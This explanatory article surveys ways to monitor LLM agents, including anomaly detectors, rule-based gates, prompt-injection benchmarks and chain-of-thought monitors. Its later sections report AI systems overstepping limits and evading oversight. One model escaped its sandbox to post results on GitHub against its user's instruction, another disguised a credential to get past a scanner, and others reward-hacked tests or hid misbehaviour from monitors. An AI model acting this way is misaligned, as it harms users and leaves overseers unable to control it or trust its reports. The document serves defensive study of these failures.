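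Naagarajan and Streif also swapped the language model that played the customer. The AUROC of a detector based on the conversation's text fell from 0.81 to 0.55, while that of the activation detector stayed at about 0.8. A baseline built on text can therefore fail when customers start to write differently, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### What labelled failures add

Other detectors learn from examples of both success and failure. On Pathak and colleagues' two datasets of traces, a model trained with labels reached 98% and 95% accuracy. It was only slightly more accurate than SVDD on the larger dataset and, like SVDD, missed short runs that looked normal.

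Labels take a lot of work to produce, so *TrajAD* created labelled data by inserting a fault at a chosen step of a correct run and having a language model write the rest as if the fault had really happened. This gave 63,484 runs, half of them faulty, with the position of each fault known. A small language model trained on these runs had an F1 of 82%, against 70% for the same model without the training. The model also had to name the faulty step and describe the fault, so that an agent could go back to the step before and try again. It succeeded 54% of the time, while the untrained models all stayed below 10%.

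To test the method on unfamiliar work, the team trained a detector on four of its five domains and tested it on the fifth, tasks in simulated physical environments. It detected faults there almost as well as a detector trained on all five, with an F1 of 83% against 84%, but its score for locating the fault was lower, at 38% against 53%. The same procedure had produced the faults in every domain, so the experiment shows that the detector can handle new tasks but leaves open whether it can find kinds of fault that nobody thought to insert.

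The attack detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* also learns from labels. The main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered a tool's inputs, outputs or both. The detector's AUROC was 0.64 when it used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, and up to 0.975 when it also used the text of the calls and responses. The attacks mostly changed the content rather than the choice of tools. For example, a thief might have the refund agent call `issue_refund` as usual but with a different card number. Even with the text, one version of the detector caught only 37% of the attacks that altered inputs alone.

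That study also shows a common flaw in testing. If runs of the same task appear in both the training and the test data, a detector can learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. The metadata detector's AUROC was 0.90 when the data was split at random, but fell to the 0.64 above when all the tasks in the test were new. On a second dataset, the best detector reached only 0.78 even after retraining. All the attacks in the main dataset were against one model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may partly have learned that model's style.

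The broadest comparison is Ma, Hofmann and colleagues' (2026) *MAADBench*. It gives teams of agents escape-room puzzles, in which they must find clues, solve them and use tools in the right order. A program labels every action without human help by checking it against the correct result for that step. Ma and colleagues released 5,200 traces from five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and tested 25 detectors on a subset of 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong.

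The best detector without training examples had an AUROC of 0.60. Training on normal actions alone raised the best result to 0.70, adding labels for 5% of the anomalies raised it to 0.80, and full labels raised it to 0.88. Planning mistakes, such as choosing puzzles in the wrong order, were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. Many of these errors are reasoning mistakes in ordinary-looking messages. That probably explains much of the contrast with the high scores on Pathak and colleagues' traces, where loops and errors were common.

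These detectors' results are hard to compare directly because the measures and data differ, but comparing what each detector needs is still useful.

| Detector | Learns from | Result on its own data | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Normal runs | F1 of 0.97 and 0.94 | Caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies at a company |
| Pathak and colleagues, SVDD | Normal runs | Accuracy of 96% and 90% | No test on other systems |
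| Naagarajan and Streif, activations | Successful runs | AUROC of 0.79 | Needs a new baseline for each domain and agent |
| Pathak and colleagues, with labels | Labelled runs | Accuracy of 98% and 95% | No test on other systems |
| *TrajAD* | Manufactured faults | F1 of 82% | F1 of 83% in a new domain, with the same kinds of fault |
| *Content-Aware Attack Detection* | Labelled attacks | AUROC of 0.975 | 0.78 on a second dataset, after retraining |
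| Ma and colleagues, best of 25 | Normal actions, or full labels | AUROC of 0.70, or 0.88 | Results vary with the model behind the agents |

Requiring labels weakens the original argument, because a team that can supply examples of every failure has already partly listed them in advance. A team with a new agent has thousands of normal runs and perhaps a handful of known failures, so the relevant results are those for detectors that learn from normal runs. These results range from excellent on rigid workflows to mediocre on subtle mistakes.

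### When the model itself changes

A shop that rents its model can also find that the model has changed while its name has stayed the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to this by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the test contained only primes. The older version nearly always guessed "prime" and the newer one nearly always guessed "not prime", so the fall reflected a change in the model's usual answer rather than its ability. With other numbers included, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

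*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned the question into a statistical test, which doesn't need to know whether any answer is right. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider's service, and measures how similar the answers are to one another:

D = (similarity within the trusted answers) + (similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

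If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To learn how large D gets by chance, the tester mixes the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates it. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration of the model 77% of the time. The team applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of the original weights.

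*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) later reported that tests on text alone work poorly when the provider makes a subtle change, such as storing the model's parameters less precisely, or substitutes another model for only some requests. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token, give a more sensitive test where the provider reveals them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) tracks them for a single output token over time. This method could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests.

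Nobody outside the provider has a trusted copy of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The shop can instead save a few hundred answers on the day it starts and compare later answers with those. This works best for changes that affect every request. When Anthropic's routing fault began, it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, so a test with 250 samples would have included about two affected requests.

Changing the model may also require a new detector. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one detector's AUROC differed by nearly 0.4 depending on which model produced the traces.

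### Unusual is not the same as harmful

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, is the best-known criticism of this approach. Researchers had spent two decades on anomaly detectors for computer networks, yet few network operators used them. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen, but an intrusion detector has to recognise new kinds of activity. Ordinary traffic also varies enormously, good test data are scarce, and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. They also described a "semantic gap", meaning that a detector reports only that something is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it's an attack and what to do about it.

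The refund agent shows the gap in both directions. The mugs get the highest total score but need no action, while the missing notes break a rule but are common enough to belong to the baseline. Most of the experiments above make the gap look narrower than it is because researchers planted the anomalies. For instance, Liu and colleagues' test data have no category for odd but harmless runs, which a live system would produce often.

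The baseline can be wrong too. If an attack is under way when the monitor starts to learn, the monitor learns the attack as normal behaviour. This affects some detectors more than others. Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector remained useful when about 30% of its supposedly successful runs were failures. Liu and colleagues' detector is designed to keep every relation between tools that it observes, so a single bad run could make it accept a bad sequence permanently.

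Normal behaviour also changes for good reasons, such as a sale or a new returns policy. Operators of ordinary software have struggled with this drift for years. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers that apply language models to software logs, still lists drift and the shortage of labels among the main difficulties.

Guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, recommends keeping a separate baseline for each agent, updating it regularly, and comparing alarms with a record of deployments. The refund agent usually reads one order per run, while an agent that forecasts stock might read 500. A baseline shared by both would have to be so wide that the refund agent could read 40 strangers' orders without setting off an alarm. Regular updates, for example using the latest 30 days of data, stop a new returns policy from setting off alarms indefinitely. If the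 deployment record shows that someone edited the agent's instructions an hour before an alarm, engineers can check that edit first.

This answers the complaint about variability better than the complaint about meaning. A record of deployments can help an engineer work out why a run is unusual, but someone still has to decide whether the run did harm. The engineer may also dismiss an alarm too quickly because it came after an expected change. The shop's record also won't include changes that the provider made.

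But rolling updates can hide gradual changes. If the share of refunds without a note rises steadily from 10% to 20% over a year, it rises by less than one percentage point a month, and a monitor whose baseline moves with it may never raise an alarm. The shop could also keep an older baseline, from a period when its staff had reviewed a sample of runs by hand, and compare the agent with both.

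## The case for checking actions against written rules

The shop's policy already forbids a $900 refund without approval and a refund without a note, both of which a learned baseline can miss. Security engineers and compliance staff therefore turn the policy into rules that software can test, then check every action the agent takes against them. The method needs no past runs, so it works on the agent's first day. Each alarm also shows which rule was broken. Staff who read "refund of $900 without approval" know what went wrong and whom to ask, which they couldn't work out from a score of 9.9.

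### Kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example for the refund agent | What the check needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required order | Find the customer before opening an order | Earlier calls in the run |
| Forbidden sequence | Never change a customer's saved card and then pay a refund in the same run | Earlier calls in the run |
| Limit on arguments | Pay refunds only to the card that paid | The call and the order record |
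| Required confirmation | Get staff approval above $200 | A record of the approval |
| Required follow-up | Write a note after every refund | The complete run |
| Limit over a run or a day | Pay one customer at most $200 a day without approval | A running total |

The forbidden sequence and the daily limit are additions to the shop's policy. Without the daily limit, the agent could pay $900 as five refunds of $180, each small enough to need no approval.

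Approval records have to come from the staff's own system. If the agent could satisfy the rule by writing "approved" in its notes, a command hidden in a customer's message could make it write that.

### One rule, three runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a small language for such rules with operators such as "before" and "after". In roughly that form, the shop's identity rule is:

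before `get_order`(o): an earlier `find_customer` call returned c, and c = owner(o)

The software looks up the owner of order o in the shop's database, because the trace may not contain it.

| Run | Calls | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kettle refund | `find_customer` returns customer 881; `get_order` opens order 5512, which belongs to 881 | Pass |
| No identity check | `get_order` opens order 5512 | Fails at the first call |
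| Another customer's order | `find_customer` returns customer 881; `get_order` opens order 7730, which belongs to customer 204 | Fails at the second call |

In the last run the agent uses its usual tools in their usual order, so a sequence score would look normal.

Kamath and colleagues tested the approach on τ-bench, whose retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the PayPal refund, although its instructions included the rule. When Agent-C checked each tool call first, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. Across 17 retail tests with malicious customers, Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 5 without Agent-C and in none with it.

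The zero follows largely from the design, since the software stops any call that breaks an encoded rule. The agent's slight improvement on ordinary retail tasks is more informative. It completed 80.5% of them within the policy, instead of 76.5%. An agent whose call is refused can often find a permitted way to finish the task.

### Before the action or after it

A gate is a check that runs before an action and can block it. An after-the-fact check reads the trace once the run is over. The same rule can often work in both, but they differ in what they can catch and in the consequences of their mistakes.

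A gate can stop the $900 before it leaves the shop's account. But it has to work quickly, using only what has happened so far, and if it blocks a valid refund, a customer doesn't get money they were owed. It also can't easily catch omissions, because there is no call to block when the agent doesn't write a note. Agent-C partly solves this by checking for required calls that haven't been made when the model tries to end the run.

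A check made after the run comes too late to stop the money going out, but it can examine the whole run and take minutes to do so. It can even use a language model to apply rules about tone, as *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) does. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't delay the customer.

A gate can do more than refuse an action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The response can be to stop, ask a person, make the model re-examine its plan or run a different action. In the paper's example, the agent must ask the user to confirm a bank transfer if the recipient isn't a verified family member. The shop could likewise hold the $900 refund until a member of staff approves it.

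### From a policy document to a gate

Writing and maintaining rules by hand takes an engineer's time. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that does most of the work automatically:

1. Code splits the written policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into a rule of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It has to choose the condition from a fixed list that people prepared. The model repeats the exercise five times, and a majority vote decides which rules to keep.
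3. Code compares each proposed rule with the descriptions of the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects rules that could not work.
4. Code saves the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence behind it.

The third step is essential. One retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no customer could have been authenticated. Another rule would have required the agent to get the customer's approval before checking a flight's status.

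The code found structural faults like these in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail ones. Most of the rest were duplicates, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate set of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can also run without error and still misstate the policy. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the system produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over runs of the agent that were recorded without a gate. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

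At runtime, the gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages and ignores the agent's claims, so a hijacked agent can't get a payment through by saying that the customer approved it. Each decision takes a few microseconds and doesn't require a call to a language model. When the gate blocks a tool call, the agent receives an error that names the rule and its clause, so it can try something else.

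Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a fairly small open-weight model as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because using the gate's own rules would have made the test circular.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
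| Share of these that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Runs that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that completed it without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The gate probably helped on airline tasks because an improper cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, which fails the task. The gain on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the gain in completing a task two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. The small loss on retail tasks could also be due to chance. The airline agent changed data a third as often with the gate, so violations fell partly because it made fewer changes.

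Stronger agents benefit less from a gate. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93% of ordinary tasks without one. Nobody outside the company behind NOMOS can fully repeat its results, because the company has published the rules and the handwritten checker but not the software.

### Why the cost differs between jobs

Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide commands in material that the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a page of them for each of its four settings. They revised the banking page after seeing it interfere with ordinary tasks, and they designed parts of the system with knowledge of the other three settings. Their results are therefore probably better than a new customer would get.

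| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The gate made the agent much safer on Slack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 76 percentage points. The agent then completed only one task in seven, which made it of little use.

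The main rule in all four settings is that the agent may send things only to targets that the user named, though in banking it may also pay anyone in the account's transaction history. Most banking customers say whom they want to pay, or have paid them before, so the rule rarely gets in the way. On Slack, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The agent has to find the link by reading messages, where it could also come across an attacker's link, and the rule cannot distinguish between the two.

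An earlier version of the Slack rules let through 15 of 105 attacks and allowed 57.1% of ordinary tasks. One repair extended a rule to tools it had silently failed to check, which stopped all 15 attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks allowed to 14.3%. The travel rules blocked few ordinary tasks, partly because one rule was weak. It checked only that the user had asked for some change, so it let a hidden command create a calendar event.

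The refund agent resembles the banking agent because the customer identifies the order and the shop's own records contain the right card. An agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays the attached invoices would be closer to the Slack case.

### Why blocked attempts are worth recording

Once a gate is in place, the shop's order records will no longer show unapproved $900 refunds. The attempts appear only in the gate's log, and there may be many. On airline tasks, NOMOS blocked 226 calls and let through 116 that changed data.

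A blocked attempt could mean the agent misunderstood the policy, someone hijacked it, or the rule is wrong. Each possibility calls for a different response. A hijacked agent may also go on to do harm that the rules permit. Yu and colleagues saw this when they used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent for office work. In nine runs, the gate blocked every attempt to send the user's data to the attacker, but the agent also deleted some of the user's emails or files on the attacker's orders. The gate allowed the deletions, so the blocked attempts were the only sign of trouble in its log.

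The record must show whether each call ran. AgentDojo scores one Slack attack by the calls the agent attempts, so it counted 11 runs as successful attacks even though the gate had blocked every malicious call in them. The survey of agent logs by Wang and colleagues compares logging systems on criteria that include permission information, such as an agent's access rights. For the shop, a useful entry would contain the attempted call and its arguments, the rule, the facts the gate relied on, and what the agent did next. The shop could then track blocked calls per hour for each rule, using the same cumulative sum it uses for other features.

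### What rules miss

The obvious objection is that checks against written rules miss violations that no rule covers. Of the 40 violations that NOMOS's retail gate let through, 21 fell under two clauses that the system had never turned into rules. One of these clauses limits where refunds can go, the kind of rule a shop would most want to enforce. The handwritten checker didn't properly cover the two clauses either until an audit found the gap. Correcting it raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. In *AgentSpec*'s tests, rules written by a language model for household robots were right in 96% of the cases they flagged, but caught only 71% of the dangerous ones.

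Supporters reply, reasonably, that the rules can list what the agent may do and block everything else. The shop then doesn't have to predict how an attacker will persuade the agent. In AgentDojo's banking tests, seven of the nine attacks depended on paying or scheduling a payment to someone the user hadn't named, so one rule covered all seven. But the Slack results show the drawback of blocking by default when the agent's job is open-ended. For such jobs, a company probably has to accept narrower rules and use a learned baseline or another monitor to look for what the rules miss.

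Policy text is also ambiguous. The airline policy requires explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but a customer's yes to a list of three changes could count as one confirmation or three. When Yu and colleagues required a separate confirmation for each change, the agent without a gate broke a rule in 66.3% of its calls that changed data. When they let one yes cover the whole list, the rate fell to 36.8%. With the gate, the rate was 2.6% on both readings. The gate clearly helped, but the size of the original problem depends on which reading was intended.

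Some interpretations of the policy are wrong. For example, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows customers to upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, and the handwritten checker contained the same error, so comparing the rule with the checker could not reveal it.

Ambiguity is a problem however a policy is applied, though, including when a language model reads the text afresh each time. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the relevant clauses and asked it to judge a sample of 159 calls. It disagreed with the handwritten checker on 77 of them. In 30 of these, the model made a mistake, such as treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. In another 43, the model and the checker interpreted the policy differently. Writing a rule at least makes the company choose an interpretation, which staff can then read and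 correct.

The hardest problem is that permitted actions can add up to harm. In 8 of 288 banking attacks, the agent obeyed the hidden command but sent the money to someone already in the account's history, which the rules allow. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments came to $41,250. Of this, $40,000 went out in four instalments of $10,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but they haven't tested one.

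A limit on the daily total would have caught the instalments, but it works only on totals that someone has decided to track. If one person controls five customer accounts and receives a $180 refund through each, the shop pays out $900 and no account exceeds the $200 limit.

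## The case for having a second model watch the first

An employee who read those five $180 refunds together might notice that all five customers described the same broken lamp in the same words. But the shop can't pay people to read 10,000 traces a day. Safety teams at AI laboratories give much of this kind of reading to a second language model. They argue that whether an action is wrong often depends on its purpose and context, so a monitor has to take into account what the customer wanted and why the agent acted.

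### A refund that passes every rule

Suppose a customer bought a $180 coffee grinder as a present. She writes to ask whether her sister could return it if she doesn't like it.

| Entry | Content | Rule check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incoming message | The customer asks whether her sister could return the grinder | None applies |
| Reasoning | A refund now would close the case without any follow-up | None applies |
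| `find_customer` | One account matches | Identity confirmed |
| `get_order` | Grinder, $180, delivery six days ago, card ending 2093 | Order belongs to this customer |
| `issue_refund` | $180 to the card ending 2093 | Inside 30 days, right card, below $200 |
| `add_note` | "Customer requested refund" | Note present |
| Outgoing message | The agent politely confirms the refund | None applies |

The run passes every rule and has the same sequence score as the kettle refund. The customer now has both the grinder and the money, so she will probably rate the service highly. But she never asked for a refund. If she had written "please refund it", the same four calls would have been correct.

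The shop could add a rule that the customer must request the refund. But customers phrase requests in thousands of ways, so software that checks this rule would probably need a language model too.

A reader can see the problem from the message and the payment alone, but the agent's reasoning helps to explain it. The reasoning suggests that the agent issues refunds to close cases quickly, which could affect many other runs. Without the reasoning, the shop might assume that the agent had mistaken a question for a request.

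### How a monitor reads a trace

The LLM judges that product teams use mostly score replies. A trace monitor compares the whole run with what the agent had permission to do. A typical system works like this:

1. Software collects the agent's instructions, the customer's messages, the tool calls and their results, and the reasoning if the operator has it. The log must link all the events of a run, since, as Wang and colleagues explain, records of isolated calls don't preserve its continuity.
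2. If the trace is too long to read at once, the software splits it into overlapping parts and passes a running summary from each part to the next.
3. The monitor answers written questions, such as whether the customer asked for this payment. It returns a category, a severity level and a short explanation that points to the relevant entries.
4. The severity level determines what happens next. The system might only log a minor case, put a more serious one in a queue for staff, and pause the agent in the worst cases.

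Splitting the trace can hide connections between calls. Suppose an agent reads one customer's address in its third call and sends it to someone else in its four-hundredth. If the two calls fall in separate parts, the monitor will detect the leak only if the summary of the earlier part mentions the address.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, describes a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Level 4 means the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI's monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests.

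One level 3 case shows why context matters. An employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The request covered debugging, but nothing in the conversation clearly allowed Astra to take the token. With permission, the same action might have been a normal part of the job.

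OpenAI now monitors customers' use of Astra as well as its own. The monitor reads the reasoning, actions, inputs and outputs while the agent works. If it finds a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to continue. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams.

This monitor doesn't hold actions for review, so harm can happen before it intervenes. Its coverage also depends on how the customer connects to the model. Some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert about them but can't link them into a full trace or pause the agent. Customers who rely on the provider's monitor should check which kind of request their software sends.

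### What the reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) provided the best-known early evidence that a monitor benefits from reading the chain of thought. OpenAI was training a reasoning model, similar to its o1 and o3-mini, to complete partly finished programs so that all their tests passed. The model could do this by writing working code or by cheating, for example by writing code that skips the tests.

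The monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with a simple prompt. One version read only the monitored model's actions, such as code edits and commands. Another also read its chain of thought, where the model often stated its plans openly, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". This second version detected far more of the cheating, and the first caught almost nothing that the second missed.

The result suggests that a monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches. Recognising a stated plan to cheat is much easier than finding a deliberate fault in 10,000 lines of code.

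OpenAI then used the monitor in training, lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cases because the reasoning no longer revealed them. The monitor read only the reasoning in this experiment, so one that also saw the code edits might have caught more.

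OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought. This limits how a provider can use its monitor's alarms. The flagged cases are an obvious source of examples for training a better-behaved model, but penalising the model's reasoning in those cases could make the monitor much less useful. An organisation that trains its own copy of an open-weight model would face the same problem.

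### Less revealing reasoning in newer models

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several laboratories, argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning is valuable but "fragile". According to the paper, a model needs written reasoning as working memory for hard tasks, so a monitor can read at least part of what leads to an action. But changes in training or model design could remove that need.

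Later in 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed tests of monitorability, which the Astra system card also uses. In each test, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. Researchers then compare the monitor's answer with what they know happened.

- They change the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the hint influenced the answer.
- They choose a problem with few possible solutions, such as one that requires a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
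- They measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated, and ask the monitor to predict it.

The score depends on both the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

score = TPR × TNR

A monitor's score is the share of bad runs it catches multiplied by the share of good runs it passes. Catching 80% of bad runs and passing 95% of good ones gives a score of 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it passes no good runs.

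OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitorability score fell at most reasoning lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning, and generally fell when the monitor read everything. The score rose when the monitor read only actions and final answers. In some tests this rise was a real improvement, because Astra's answers were more explicit about the hint that had influenced them, but in others it resulted from flaws in the test.

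Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often wrote little or nothing before it acted, which left the monitor with less evidence. When OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length, most of the gap disappeared. A gap remained on a few tests, including one where a hint changed Astra's answers to health questions but its reasoning made it look as if it had reached them independently.

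The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra needs less written reasoning than earlier models. It estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the estimate too high.

Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning when told to. OpenAI tested this with mostly harmless instructions, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could, in principle, shape it to mislead a monitor.

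Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, and in a few cases even a monitor with access to its actions missed the behaviour. OpenAI also concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model deliberately doing badly in a test. But Astra showed no sign of being able to conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else, so misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning should still leave evidence.

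These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when asked to hide something, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. OpenAI's 2025 study identified direct pressure on the reasoning during training as the danger, but the company is fairly confident that it applied no significant pressure of this kind.

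The decline also makes some of OpenAI's good results harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor assigned level 3 or higher to 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI judged these runs from the chain of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the difference may come from cases the monitor missed. Some of the flags may also be false.

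Future models may be even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped transformer. This design passes data through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design didn't cause the increase in control. The experts mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

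An organisation that rents its model depends on summaries of the model's reasoning, which may be missing. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs. The organisation's monitor should therefore be able to work from messages and actions alone, and use summaries as extra evidence when they are available.

### Monitoring long tasks at OpenAI

Some of the most useful evidence comes from systems in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. When it reached a technical restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

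In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment that restricted its access), then published the results on GitHub.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from a test server. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential that the scanner had detected. Checking each action separately could miss this because each step might look acceptable, even though the user wouldn't have approved the outcome.

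OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trace as it grows. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. In one miss, which some companies would probably take more seriously, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to log in to some that belonged to other employees.

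OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is encouraging, but OpenAI published no miss rate or false positive rate. It also tested the safeguards on the same kinds of failure it had designed them to address, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds. The comparison is also less exact because the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations.

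### Approving actions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a different design. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran most commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a model reads each risky action and decides whether to let it run. The model is a gate, like the software that enforces written rules, but it also judges whether the user's request covers the action.

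Simple actions such as reading a file don't go through the classifier. The rest go to a fast filter, and the classifier reasons about an action only if the filter flags it. The classifier's instructions list more than twenty rules about what to block and explain what counts as permission. For example, asking "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a change. The shop could use similar guidance for the coffee grinder, since asking about returns doesn't authorise a refund.

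The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's text so that a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict, and removes tool results because they might contain an attacker's commands. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made the classifier less accurate on Anthropic's set of real overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

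| Test | Number of actions | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. More worryingly, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which the classifier took as permission to overwrite the project's history. Supporters say the main advantage of a second model is that it can judge what a request covers, but that judgement was the main source of error here.

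When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system asks the user to step in. If the agent is running without a user, the process ends instead.

By August 2026 Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected Claude's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a command in the approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

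This is good evidence that a monitor can outperform a tired person who clicks through prompts, but weaker evidence that it can outperform a careful reviewer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given Claude different work. Another model graded the harm, so its mistakes could also affect the comparison.

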